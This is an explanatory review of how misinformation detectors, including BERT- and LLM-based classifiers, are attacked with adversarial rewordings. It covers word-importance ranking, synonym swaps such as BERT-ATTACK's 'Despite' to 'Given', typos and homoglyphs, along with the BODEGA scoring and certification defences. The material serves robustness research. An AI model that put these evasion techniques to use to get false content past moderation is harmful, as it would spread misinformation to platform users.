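# Adversarial robustness of fake-news and health-misinformation detectors trained on tweets and news articles

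## How misinformation detectors work and how attacks on them are measured

A misinformation detector is a text classifier, a program that labels a post, headline or article as either misinformation (or "not credible") or acceptable. Large platforms run these programs on user submissions, sometimes to choose what human moderators review and sometimes to remove content automatically. Researchers train detectors on tweets and news stories that people have labelled, then test them on held-out texts from the same collection. Accuracy above 90% on such a test is common.

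But nobody wrote those test texts to get past the detector. Someone whose false story a platform has blocked has good reason to reword it and try again. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) illustrates this with a headline similar to messages from a 2020 misinformation campaign in Poland: "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Suppose a detector blocks this headline and the writer changes "approaching" to "coming". The story is still false, but if the detector now lets it through, the new version is an *adversarial example*, a text altered slightly so that the detector changes its verdict although the correct label stays the same. *Robustness* is how well a detector keeps its correct verdicts when somebody alters the texts.

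The same three researchers built BODEGA (Benchmark fOr aDversarial Example Generation in credibility Assessment), an open benchmark that runs automated attacks on detectors and scores the results. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a competition that reused BODEGA and added a set of tweets about COVID-19.

### From text to verdict

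Detectors are trained on labelled texts. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Covid19 Fake News Detection*, Wani, Joshi and colleagues (2021) divided 10,700 posts, each marked real or fake, into 6,420 for training, 2,140 for choosing between versions of a model and 2,140 for the final test. Before training their simpler networks, they removed HTML tags, special characters and very common words such as "the", put everything in lower case and reduced the remaining words to their stems. The program then splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers (an embedding) that the network can calculate with. Detectors encounter unfamiliar words even without an attacker. In this dataset, 2,998 distinct tokens in the test set never occur in the training set.

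For a text x, the network ends with two raw numbers, z₀ for "acceptable" and z₁ for "misinformation", and a function known as softmax turns them into a score:

s(x) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

The score s(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the scores for the two classes add up to 1. If s(x) exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the verdict is misinformation. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to fit the scores for the training texts to their labels as closely as it can. The weights then stay fixed until the operator retrains the model. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same verdict, and to change it an attacker only has to lower the score to 0.5, however high it began.

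Four kinds of network are common in robustness experiments. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) reads the tokens in order, once forwards and once backwards, and keeps a running summary. The one in BODEGA is small, with about a million adjustable weights, and learns only from the labelled texts of its task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a representation of each token from all the other tokens at once. It learns general patterns of English from a huge body of text before it is trained to detect misinformation. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had a longer initial training on more text. Larger language models, such as Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, have billions of weights and generate text. A developer can either train them further on labelled examples or ask them for a verdict without further training. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) asks an 8-billion-weight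 Llama 3.1 for verdicts, with its randomness set close to zero to keep its answers consistent.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes a progression from early BERT detectors to fine-tuned models, models that draw on stores of knowledge, and "zero-shot" models, which have no training for the task. It also reports that detectors still have trouble with subtle manipulation and short texts. Bigger models tend to be more accurate on unaltered texts, but the task matters at least as much. Gemma with 7 billion weights reached an F-score (a 0 to 1 measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.97 on BODEGA's fact-checking task but only 0.68 on its propaganda task.

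### Style, evidence and threads

Detectors also differ in their input. A style-based detector receives only the text. It cannot look anything up, so it can only learn the wording patterns that separate credible from non-credible texts in its training data.

An evidence-based detector takes a claim and a passage from a trusted source, and outputs whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. In BODEGA, the passages come from Wikipedia, and people matched them to the claims beforehand. A system in practical use would also have to decide which claims to check and find the sources itself. Some of the newest systems attempt this search. *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025) describes language models that retrieve outside documents before giving a verdict.

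A third source of clues is the social-media thread, which includes the original post and its replies. Some systems also use the accounts that shared the post and the path it took. But replies and shares don't exist until the post is public, as *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* points out. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) reviews attempts to fill this gap with simulated sharing patterns. It also notes a worry that a language model can rewrite a false story to hide the usual signs that style-based detectors rely on.

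What an attacker can change depends on the detector's input. The author of an article controls all of its text, while an attacker targeting a thread can add replies from anonymous accounts. Attackers can also edit evidence passages that come from Wikipedia, so BODEGA lets an attack alter the whole input, including the evidence. This assumption seems generous to the attacker in fact checking, because someone spreading a false claim would have to edit a Wikipedia article and the edit would have to last.

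### Where the labels come from

A detector's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels, so its meaning depends on who assigned them and by what rule. The easiest rule is to give every article from an outlet the same label. BODEGA's hyperpartisan-news task does this with articles from SemEval-2019, a language-technology competition. Journalists at BuzzFeed and the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated the bias of whole news sites, and each article gets its site's rating. Articles from strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing sites are labelled non-credible, even if they are accurate.

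The propaganda labels are much finer-grained. Professional annotators went through 371 newspaper articles and marked the passages that used any of 14 techniques, such as name-calling or flag-waving. BODEGA splits the articles into sentences and counts a sentence as non-credible if any of it overlaps with a marked passage, even if the sentence is true.

Labels for single statements come closest to what most people mean by "false". Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, introduced LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. A PolitiFact editor rated each statement on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true" and wrote an analysis to justify the rating. The statements are hard for a detector to classify because they average only 18 tokens and don't contain the evidence behind their ratings. For example, Nancy Pelosi's statement that under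 the health care law "everybody will have lower rates" was rated "false" because analyses showed that some people would pay more, which can't be inferred from the wording. Wang's best text-only network predicted the right rating 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating.

In Twitter rumour datasets, the label applies to a thread. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016) treats a rumour as a circulating story that nobody has yet verified, so the label doesn't mean that the story is false. Journalists read through timelines of heavily retweeted posts from five breaking news events and marked 1,972 of 5,802 tweets as rumours. Researchers still use versions of this dataset, called PHEME. *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025) uses a nine-event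 version alongside Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections whose creators started from stories on fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

BODEGA takes its threads from a dataset that Han, Gao and Ciravegna (2019) expanded by nearly 200% in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation*. Their software compared unlabelled tweets with rumours that people had already identified, and copied the label to tweets that were similar enough. One of BODEGA's sample threads of non-credible content opens with accurate reports that the suspects in the Charlie Hebdo shooting were dead.

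In COVID-19 data, a tweet's label depends on a particular claim. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, began with 90 claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading, searched 182 million tweets for each, and kept the 20 closest matches per claim. Three volunteers sorted each tweet into one of eight categories, such as misinformation, debunk, question or comment. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After undecidable tweets were dropped, 1,722 remained.

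InCrediblAE reduced the categories to two, based on whether a tweet supports the known false claim. One such claim is that N95 masks block few if any virus particles. A tweet that calls masks "a fashion statement" because the virus is too small to filter is labelled misinformation. Another tweet, just as full of micron figures, says that an N95 blocks 95% of tiny particles, so it is not labelled misinformation, even though it ends by declaring that surgical masks cannot stop the spread. Wani and colleagues used 10,700 posts with simpler labels. The real posts come from verified accounts and the fake ones from fact-checking sites and tools, so it is unclear how much of the team's best accuracy, 98.41%, reflects the kind of source.

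InCrediblAE's five tasks, of which the first four come from BODEGA, look like this:

| Task | One text is | "Non-credible" means | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | an article | it comes from a hyperpartisan outlet | 60,235 | 400 | 50.0% |
| Propaganda | a sentence | it contains a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 | 29.4% |
| Fact checking | a claim with evidence | the evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 51.3% |
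| Rumours | a Twitter thread | it starts from a rumour | 8,694 | 415 | 32.7% |
| COVID-19 | a tweet | it supports a known false claim | 1,130 | 595 | 42.6% |

### What counts as an attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies adversarial examples under *evasion attacks*, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model or its training data. The detector under attack in an experiment is the *victim classifier*. A *query* is one submission of a text to that detector to see its verdict or score.

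Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can calculate directly which words raise or lower the score. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the detector's answers to queries. BODEGA assumes *grey-box* access, in which the attacker sees the scores and knows the detector's general design and training data, but not its weights.

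Opinions differ on which assumption is realistic. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Przybyła and colleagues argue that this setting is too restrictive because nearly all developers build on the same few published language models, so an outsider can make a good guess at the design. They concede that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, not even numerical scores. Without scores, an attacker can't tell that a rewording which lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80 is progress. Grey-box results therefore probably overstate how easily an outsider could evade a live platform's detector. BODEGA also sets no limit on the number of queries, but it records them, so readers can judge whether a cap on submissions would have stopped a given attack.

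The other choice is what counts as a successful attack. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it changes the detector's verdict in either direction. Such changes show that the detector is brittle, but some are no use to a propagandist, such as when the detector catches a false story it had previously missed. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if misinformation that the detector had correctly flagged now passes as credible. The *confusion rate* is the share of attacked texts for which the verdict changed. Some studies instead report an "attack success rate", which in *Toward a Safer Web* includes only failures to recognise false information and is therefore closer to the targeted count.

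### The BODEGA score

A high confusion rate is easy to get by wrecking the text. One paraphrasing program in Przybyła and colleagues' tests changed the verdict on 82% of news articles, but its output had almost nothing in common with the originals. The usual remedy is to cap how far an attack may alter a text and then measure the drop in accuracy. The cap is hard to justify, because nobody can say how many words one may swap in a news story before it stops being the same story. BODEGA turns the procedure around. The verdict has to change, and the score then depends on how much of the original survives:

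BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score

The confusion score is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. The semantic score estimates how similar the two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The character score does the same for spelling:

character score = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. An attack's overall result is its average BODEGA score over all the texts it tried, counting each failure as 0. Because the score's three parts are multiplied, a near-zero value for any one of them brings the whole score close to zero, as happened with the paraphrasing program, which got 0.00.

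In one example from the propaganda task, a 131-character sentence opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to say that the Trump administration is plainly firm with Russia. Annotators had marked it as propaganda, and a BiLSTM agreed with 94.76% certainty. BERT-ATTACK, an attack program that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, tried 26 reformulations before finding one that worked, which replaced "Despite" with "Given". This lowered the propaganda score from 0.948 to 0.453, just under the threshold, so the BiLSTM labelled the sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty.

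Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits, since the two words share only an "i" and a later "e". The character score is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.954, and the confusion score is 1. If the semantic score were, say, 0.8, the BODEGA score for this pair would be about 0.76.

Although the edit is small, it may not preserve the sentence's meaning, because "Despite" sets the hysteria against the conclusion, while "Given" makes it a reason for the conclusion. The loaded phrase about the left remains, and it is presumably why the sentence received its label, so the label still holds and the new verdict is wrong.

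### Why meaning needs its own model

The character score can't settle such questions, and it can rank two changes in the wrong order. In the headline about radioactive dust, replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven character edits in 67 characters, for a score of 0.90. Inserting "not" before "approaching" takes four and scores 0.94, although it negates the headline's warning.

Measures that count shared words have the same problem. BLEU and ROUGE are two standard measures of this kind, used for translations and summaries. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) shows that a text can still score high after a few added negations reverse its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase can score low. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.31 for BLEU and 0.47 for ROUGE, compared with 0.92 for a RoBERTa model trained to rate similarity.

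BODEGA takes its semantic score from BLEURT-20, a separate neural network trained on human ratings of machine translations. This training allows BLEURT-20 to recognise a synonym or paraphrase that shares few letters with the original. For longer texts, BODEGA matches each sentence with its closest counterpart in the altered version, scores each pair and averages the scores.

A learned measure can also miss changes in meaning. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, show that BLEURT-20 gives 0.67 to a sentence that rewords the original and negates it. They report penalties of 0.15 for a negation, 0.09 for an antonym, 0.08 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, 0.06 for a misspelling and 0.05 for a changed number, compared with 0.81 for a completely unrelated translation. This order is nearly the reverse of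 what misinformation research needs, since a changed number can make a true claim false, while lower case leaves the meaning unchanged. Their own version, NegBLEURT, is highly sensitive to negation (0.93) but still barely sensitive to a changed number (0.09).

Averaging over sentences dilutes these errors further. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article has its meaning reversed and scores 0.67, and the other nineteen score 1, the article scores 0.98. Przybyła and colleagues also advise caution about the semantic scores in the rumour task, because the language of tweets is far from the well-formed text that the scoring models learn from.

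This problem affects fact checking most, because a single name or date can decide the label, so InCrediblAE's organisers had people re-rate a sample of the fact-checking attacks by hand. In one of the 20 best-scoring alterations that BERT-ATTACK made to BODEGA's fact-checking texts, it changed the year a claim gave for the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. It didn't change the evidence passage, which gives the year as 1986 and therefore supports the original claim but refutes the altered one. If the BiLSTM classified the original correctly, it also classified the altered version correctly, but BODEGA still counted the changed verdict as a success for the attacker.

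## Theory: why a small wording change can reverse a verdict

A detector's verdict depends only on which side of a threshold its score falls. A wording change that moves the score across the threshold therefore reverses the verdict, even if the claim stays the same. A small detector whose score can be calculated by hand shows how one word can do this.

### A toy detector

Logistic regression is one of the simplest text classifiers. It gives each word a fixed weight, which is positive if the word points towards misinformation in the training texts and negative if it points towards acceptable content. It adds the weights of the words in a text to a constant b, and converts the total z into a score:

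z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the softmax formula again, with z = z₁ − z₀. The score is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0.

This example uses the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" with an invented b of −1.2 and invented word weights. Five of the words have the weights below, and the rest have a weight of zero.

| Word | Weight | Score if the word is deleted |
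|---|---|---|
| approaching | +1.6 | 0.45 |
| radioactive | +0.9 | 0.62 |
| dust | +0.4 | 0.73 |
| Ukrainian | +0.3 | 0.75 |
| power | −0.6 | 0.88 |

The total is −1.2 + 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80 and a verdict of misinformation. Replacing "approaching" with "coming", which we assume has a weight of 0.1, lowers the total by 1.5 to −0.1. The score drops to 0.475, and the detector accepts the headline. In this detector, an edit hides misinformation whenever it removes more weight than the original total z, which is 1.4 here.

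Misspelling the word as "aproaching" also works. The misspelt form never occurred in training, so it has no weight, and the score drops to 0.45 as if the word were missing. Writing "not approaching" makes the headline reassuring but leaves the score at 0.80, because the toy detector scores individual words rather than the claim they make, and "not" has a weight of zero.

How far it resembles BERT and its successors, which take context into account, is an empirical question.

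### Cues in place of facts

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression on headlines from FakeNewsNet, a collection that draws on fact-checking sites. The words that counted most heavily towards "unreliable" were mostly celebrity names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Words such as "season", "awards" and "the" counted towards "reliable". This model was right about 78% of the time, while a BERT model that also received the full article reached only 81%. The names had high weights because most of the unreliable stories in the collection have clickbait titles about celebrities. This pattern reflects which stories fact-checkers choose to check, and a false story about somebody less famous would lack the cue.

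Detectors can also learn to recognise publishers. In NELA, another news collection, every article inherits the reliability label of its outlet. RoBERTa reached 96.94% accuracy when the same outlets supplied both training and test articles. On outlets absent from training, its average fell to 80.36%, with large differences between runs. That is still well above chance, so some of what RoBERTa learned carries over to new outlets, but a good part of the original score seems to have come from recognising the outlet.

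Such correlations arise even if nobody intends them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that no single word should reveal the label in a task that requires understanding, so that a text containing any given word is equally likely to have either of two labels. They then suppose that the people who collect the data discard a share r of the texts that combine a certain word with one of the labels. Among the remaining texts with that word, the share with the other label is

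1 / (2 − r)

Suppose half of all stories about a certain actor are false, and fact-checkers leave half of the true ones out of the collection because they find them dull. Then r is 0.5, and two-thirds of the collected stories about the actor are false. Gathering more stories in the same way doesn't help, because the share converges to two-thirds. The held-out test texts have the same imbalance, so a detector that relies on the actor's name does well on them.

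The starting assumption is arguably too strict when writers aren't trying to get past the detector. Some words may really be more common in false stories, and a detector that uses them will be right more often than not. Gardner and colleagues accept a version of this point for film reviews, where "amazing" is useful evidence if the only goal is to classify ordinary reviews accurately. The objection is much weaker for misinformation written to evade a detector, because the writer can choose words that the detector doesn't associate with false stories.

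Larger networks also learn these correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Words that correlated strongly with a label in the training data raised the probability of that label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than weakly correlated words did.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested misinformation detectors for the same tendency. They arranged the training texts so that tone predicted the label (for instance, most false stories were negative and most true ones positive), then reversed the pairing in the test set. On the PHEME rumours, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, was 31.0% accurate after this training and 89.7% accurate after training on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy fell less on tweets about COVID-19, from 82.0% to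 66.0% on a set of conspiracy theories and from 96.1% to 90.2% on a set about vaccines. On a few other collections, a reversed cue raised accuracy.

This test is deliberately harsh. It shows what a detector will learn when an easy cue is available, not how much a normally trained detector depends on that cue. However, after training on misinformation data in which a language model had made tone and label coincide, DeBERTa became up to 26.7% more accurate at ordinary sentiment classification, a task it had not been trained for. That improvement is hard to explain unless DeBERTa had partly learned to tell positive text from negative.

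### Misspellings and look-alike characters

A misspelt word has no weight in the toy detector. Modern networks instead use a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to break any unfamiliar word into smaller pieces. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), a typo turns "inspire" into "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". What BERT learned about "inspire" is attached to a different token.

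The damage from a typo depends on which word it breaks. In a test of film-review sentiment, one typo in each sentence's most influential word reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least influential word reduced it only to 91.7%. So broken tokens seem to do harm mainly by removing a cue. Readers also tended to miss the typos that hurt BERT most. Ten people had three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With five typos in a sentence, they noticed a problem in about 41 of 100 sentences when the typos were in uninfluential words, which are often very common ones such as "it", but in only 19 when the typos were in influential words.

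Random errors are much less harmful to some systems. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes an early experiment on news and newsgroup texts in which errors in up to 40% of the words hurt simple word-counting classifiers less than expected. Long texts presumably repeat their evidence often enough that random errors leave some of it intact.

An attacker can also change how a model processes a word without changing how the word looks. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but is encoded differently, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which examines attacks on fact-verification systems, explains that homoglyphs and invisible characters make the tokenizer output either a generic "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces. In its experiments, an automated search often altered the names and main verbs that the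 claim depended on.

The best-controlled evidence on tokenizers comes from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 language models that were identical except for the tokenizer and tested them on clean and altered versions of easy questions. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, reduced the models' accuracy by 53% on average. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such characters back to plain letters before splitting the text, lost only 11%. This strongly supports the idea that the damage happens at the tokenizer.

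Their results for ordinary errors are less clear. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which works on single bytes and has no word pieces to break, lost 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11%. But on a broader mix of English noise it lost 14%, almost the same as the average of 15%, so fragmented words can't be the whole explanation. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It reports that performance on two tests dropped by only about 3% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received Chinese text one character at a time, an unusual way to split it.

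Rare pieces may matter more than splitting itself. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can become "ass" and "sembly". Single characters appear very often in training data, but "sembly" hardly ever does, so training has barely adjusted the numbers that represent that token.

### Distance from the boundary

Another explanation for reversed verdicts is that many texts lie close to the detector's decision boundary, which consists of the texts for which z is exactly 0. "Close" can mean that the score is near 0.5, or that only a few edits separate the text from one on the other side. A text can be close in one sense but not the other. For example, the propaganda sentence's score was far from 0.5, but BERT-ATTACK moved the sentence across the boundary by replacing only "Despite" with "Given", which lowered z from about 2.9 to −0.2.

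This explanation has the least evidence of all. Adversarial examples tend to end up just beyond the threshold because attack programs stop as soon as the verdict changes, so their position there doesn't support the explanation. A proper test would require the smallest number of edits that reverses the verdict on each ordinary text. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that number, because the program may have missed a smaller set of edits.

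A detector can be highly confident in a wrong verdict. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, detectors that had learned a misleading cue became more confident as their accuracy fell.

### The number of variants

Even if only a tiny fraction of rewordings cross the boundary, an attacker has a great many to choose from. Suppose a text has n replaceable words and each has k possible substitutes. Each word can then take k + 1 forms, counting the original, so the number of variants is

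(k + 1)ⁿ

A headline with eight replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, variants. For an article with 300 replaceable words and 50 substitutes for each, the number has 513 digits. Most of these would be gibberish, but an attacker limited to small edits still has many options. The headline has 40 variants that differ from it by one word. The article has 15,000 that differ by one word and another 112 million that differ by two.

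Nobody can check all of these combinations. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for attacks on the explanations that accompany a verdict, and calls an exhaustive check computationally intractable. It therefore limits both the number of candidate replacements per word and the share of words that may change. Even when the 30 words to change are already chosen, 50 candidates for each still leave about 10⁵¹ combinations.

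The number of possible rewordings doesn't by itself make a detector vulnerable, because a detector that judged the claim correctly would give every faithful rewording the same verdict. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) supports this with an experiment on film reviews. Its attack program, TextFooler, reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing the words that most influenced the model's predictions. Replacing the same share of words at random reduced accuracy only to 68.3%. The attack therefore needs influential words to replace as well as many variants to choose from.

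A long article gives an attacker more places to try a change, but it may also contain more cues that the attacker has to remove. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that this is why rumour threads are relatively hard to attack, since each of the many posts in a thread may carry some evidence. Jin and colleagues found that it was easy to make a real article look fake to a detector and much harder to make a fake one look real. A detector that works by spotting signs of fakery would behave this way, because adding one sign can be enough to get an article labelled fake, while getting it labelled real may require removing all of them.

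### How attack programs search

An attacker with grey-box access can't see the toy detector's weights, but can estimate their effects by deleting each word in turn and querying the detector with the remaining words. The last column of the table above shows the results. Deleting "approaching" lowers the score the most, so the attacker ranks it as the most important word.

TextFooler also begins by ranking the words by how much the score drops when each is deleted. It skips very common words such as "the" and starts with the most important word. It looks up to 50 near-synonyms for that word, discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and queries the detector with the rest. If any of them changes the verdict, TextFooler chooses the one closest to the original meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score the most and moves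 on to the next word. Because it never revisits an earlier choice, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at between two and eight per word, rather than exponentially.

BERT-ATTACK works similarly, but it masks each word instead of deleting it and takes its substitutes from BERT. These substitutes fit the context, so the result usually reads well. But they can still differ in meaning from the original words, which is how "Given" replaced "Despite" and 1987 replaced 1986.

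DeepWordBug finds the important words and substitutes, removes, inserts or reorders their letters so that the detector no longer recognises them. In the toy detector, this can only bring a word's weight to zero, whereas a well-chosen synonym can have a negative weight and count towards the opposite verdict. This may partly explain why, in tests by Przybyła and colleagues, character edits changed fewer verdicts than most word-level attacks, though they kept texts closest to the originals.

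All three programs can miss combinations of substitutions, because they keep only the best single step. In a network that takes context into account, two substitutions may together change the verdict even if neither lowers the score by itself. Population-based programs avoid this problem by working on many variants at once. BODEGA's genetic algorithm copies and combines the most promising variants over several generations, and SememePSO, another of its programs, moves a swarm of variants through the space of possible texts. The genetic algorithm's thorough search takes many queries. It made more than 800 on average for a single sentence in the propaganda task, while every other program made fewer than 150.

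### What a certificate guarantees

If an attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the search may have missed a change that works. A certificate removes this doubt for a particular text by proving that nothing in a stated set of permitted changes will alter the verdict.

The toy detector is easy to certify because its weights add up. It is enough to replace every word with its lowest-weighted permitted substitute and check whether z stays above 0. Suppose the attacker may only replace "approaching" with "nearing" (weight 1.2) and "radioactive" with "toxic" (weight 0.7). In the worst case z falls from 1.4 to 0.8, so no combination of these swaps can reverse the verdict. If the list of substitutes also includes "coming", the verdict can no longer be certified, even though the detector is unchanged.

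In a deep network the effects of words don't add up, so this shortcut is unavailable. Randomised smoothing offers a way round. It replaces the detector F with the average of its outputs over many randomly disturbed copies of the input u:

G(u) = average of F(u + δ), where δ is random noise with standard deviation σ

A small movement of u shifts the whole cloud of disturbed copies only slightly, so the average can't jump. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, give the standard result. If the smoothed detector assigns probability p₁ to its preferred class and p₂ to the runner-up, its verdict stays the same for every input within the distance

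R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28σ. With 0.6 and 0.4 it is only 0.25σ. More noise gives a larger radius but may make the detector less accurate on unaltered texts. In practice a program has to estimate the average from a sample of disturbed copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

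This formula suits images, where one can add a little noise to every pixel. Noise can't be added directly to a word, so Moon and colleagues add it to the numbers inside the network. The resulting radius is a distance between lists of numbers, and it doesn't translate into a number of words. Whether "coming" falls within the radius around "approaching" depends on where the network places the two words.

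Smoothing can also work with words directly, as in SAFER, a 2020 method based on random synonym swaps that Moon and colleagues use for comparison. Suppose a detector decides by majority vote over many copies of a text, with each word randomly exchanged for one from its own list of synonyms, and 80% of the votes are for "misinformation". If an attacker replaces a word with another whose list shares 90% of its entries, that percentage can fall by at most 10 points. Two such replacements leave at least 60% of the votes for "misinformation", so they cannot reverse the verdict. Three could produce an even split, so the certificate covers only two.

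The calculation depends on knowing the synonym lists in advance. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work finding that defences built on synonym lists are often brittle when the defender does not know which substitutions an attack uses, and they consider such knowledge unrealistic in many cases. BERT-ATTACK draws its substitutions from context instead of a thesaurus, so many of them will be missing from any list. A certificate for synonyms also does not cover typos, homoglyphs or a complete rewrite.

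A certificate also does not show that the verdict is right. If a smoothed detector classifies a false story as acceptable, that mistake can be certified just as firmly as a correct verdict. And if the permitted changes include one that makes a true claim false, a detector guaranteed to keep the same verdict must be wrong about one of the two versions.

### Accuracy, size and robustness

Among older models, accuracy and robustness often rose together, as one would expect if better detectors understood texts better. Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally harder to attack, with BERT ahead of two simpler networks. But this pattern breaks down for larger models. In BODEGA, the Gemma models were mostly more accurate than BERT, yet easier to attack on three of the four tasks. Przybyła and colleagues say that their results don't explain this and leave the question open.

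Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models handle spelling errors better. Altıntaş and colleagues compared models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights that shared a tokenizer, and found that they lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered questions. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models cope better with scrambled and misspelt text, although even the largest remain sensitive to it. The disagreement may come partly from what each team measured. Chai and colleagues compared models of up to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4, largely on raw scores, which rise with general ability. Altıntaş and colleagues measured the loss relative to each model's own score on clean text, which is closer to a measure of robustness.

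A general reason for the gap is that accuracy is an average over unaltered texts, while an attack searches thousands of variants for the worst case. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more robust to attacks. This makes the BODEGA result possible, but it doesn't predict it or explain why a larger model should do worse.

Shared cues can't account for everything either. When Jin and colleagues tested a second network on film reviews they had altered to fool a first, it still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. If both networks had relied on the same words, the edits should usually have fooled both. Some of the weakness must therefore be specific to each trained model, and theory is of little use in predicting where it will lie.

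The BERT and Gemma detectors in BODEGA also differ in more than size. Przybyła and colleagues retrained all of BERT's weights for each task, but to save computing power they adapted Gemma through a small set of additional weights and stored the model at reduced precision. The two also have different tokenizers and pretraining texts. Any of these differences might affect robustness, and comparing the finished detectors can't separate their effects.

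## Tests with hand-written and rule-based edits to headlines, statements and articles

Adding "not" to the headline about radioactive dust reversed its claim but left the toy detector's score at 0.80. Researchers test real detectors for the same failure by changing a fact without changing the style. The correct label changes with the fact, so a detector fails if its label stays the same. A propagandist could exploit this failure by altering the facts in a genuine news story that the detector classifies as real.

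### Articles with altered facts

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) tested Fakebox, a ready-made detector with a reported accuracy above 95%. Fakebox scores how closely an article resembles professionally written news. It labels articles "impartial" above 0.6, "biased" below 0.4 and "unsure" in between. On 6,335 unaltered articles, it labelled 2,184 of the 3,164 fake ones "biased". But it also labelled 1,477 of the 3,171 real ones "biased", more than the 1,159 it labelled "impartial". Many of the real articles labelled "biased" seemed amateurishly written.

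The team then hand-edited real articles that Fakebox had accepted. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout an article about the Republican Party and Walmart lowered the score by only 0.0073. Swapping subject and object, for example so that a gangster shot a policeman rather than the reverse, didn't change the score. They also merged two unrelated real articles, one about Walmart (score 0.7151) and one about politics in Cleveland (0.7652), and the result scored 0.8585.

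Zhou, Guan and colleagues don't report how many articles they edited, so their examples show that the failure occurs but not how often. The merged article is also weak evidence, because two true stories side by side are misleading only if readers infer a connection between them.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" from New York Times articles and inserted the same number elsewhere, so that the count of negations would not reveal which articles had been edited. They then trained a detector based on Grover, a language model that can both write and detect fake news, on examples of the edited and original articles. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% with ten.

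The small size of the edits doesn't explain this result, because the team also trained the same kind of detector to recognise machine-written text, and it was right 95% of the time even when a language model had written only one sentence of the article. However, some of the "fake" articles in the negation test were probably still accurate, because the added negation had changed the meaning of only 60% of the edited articles that human readers mistook for real ones.

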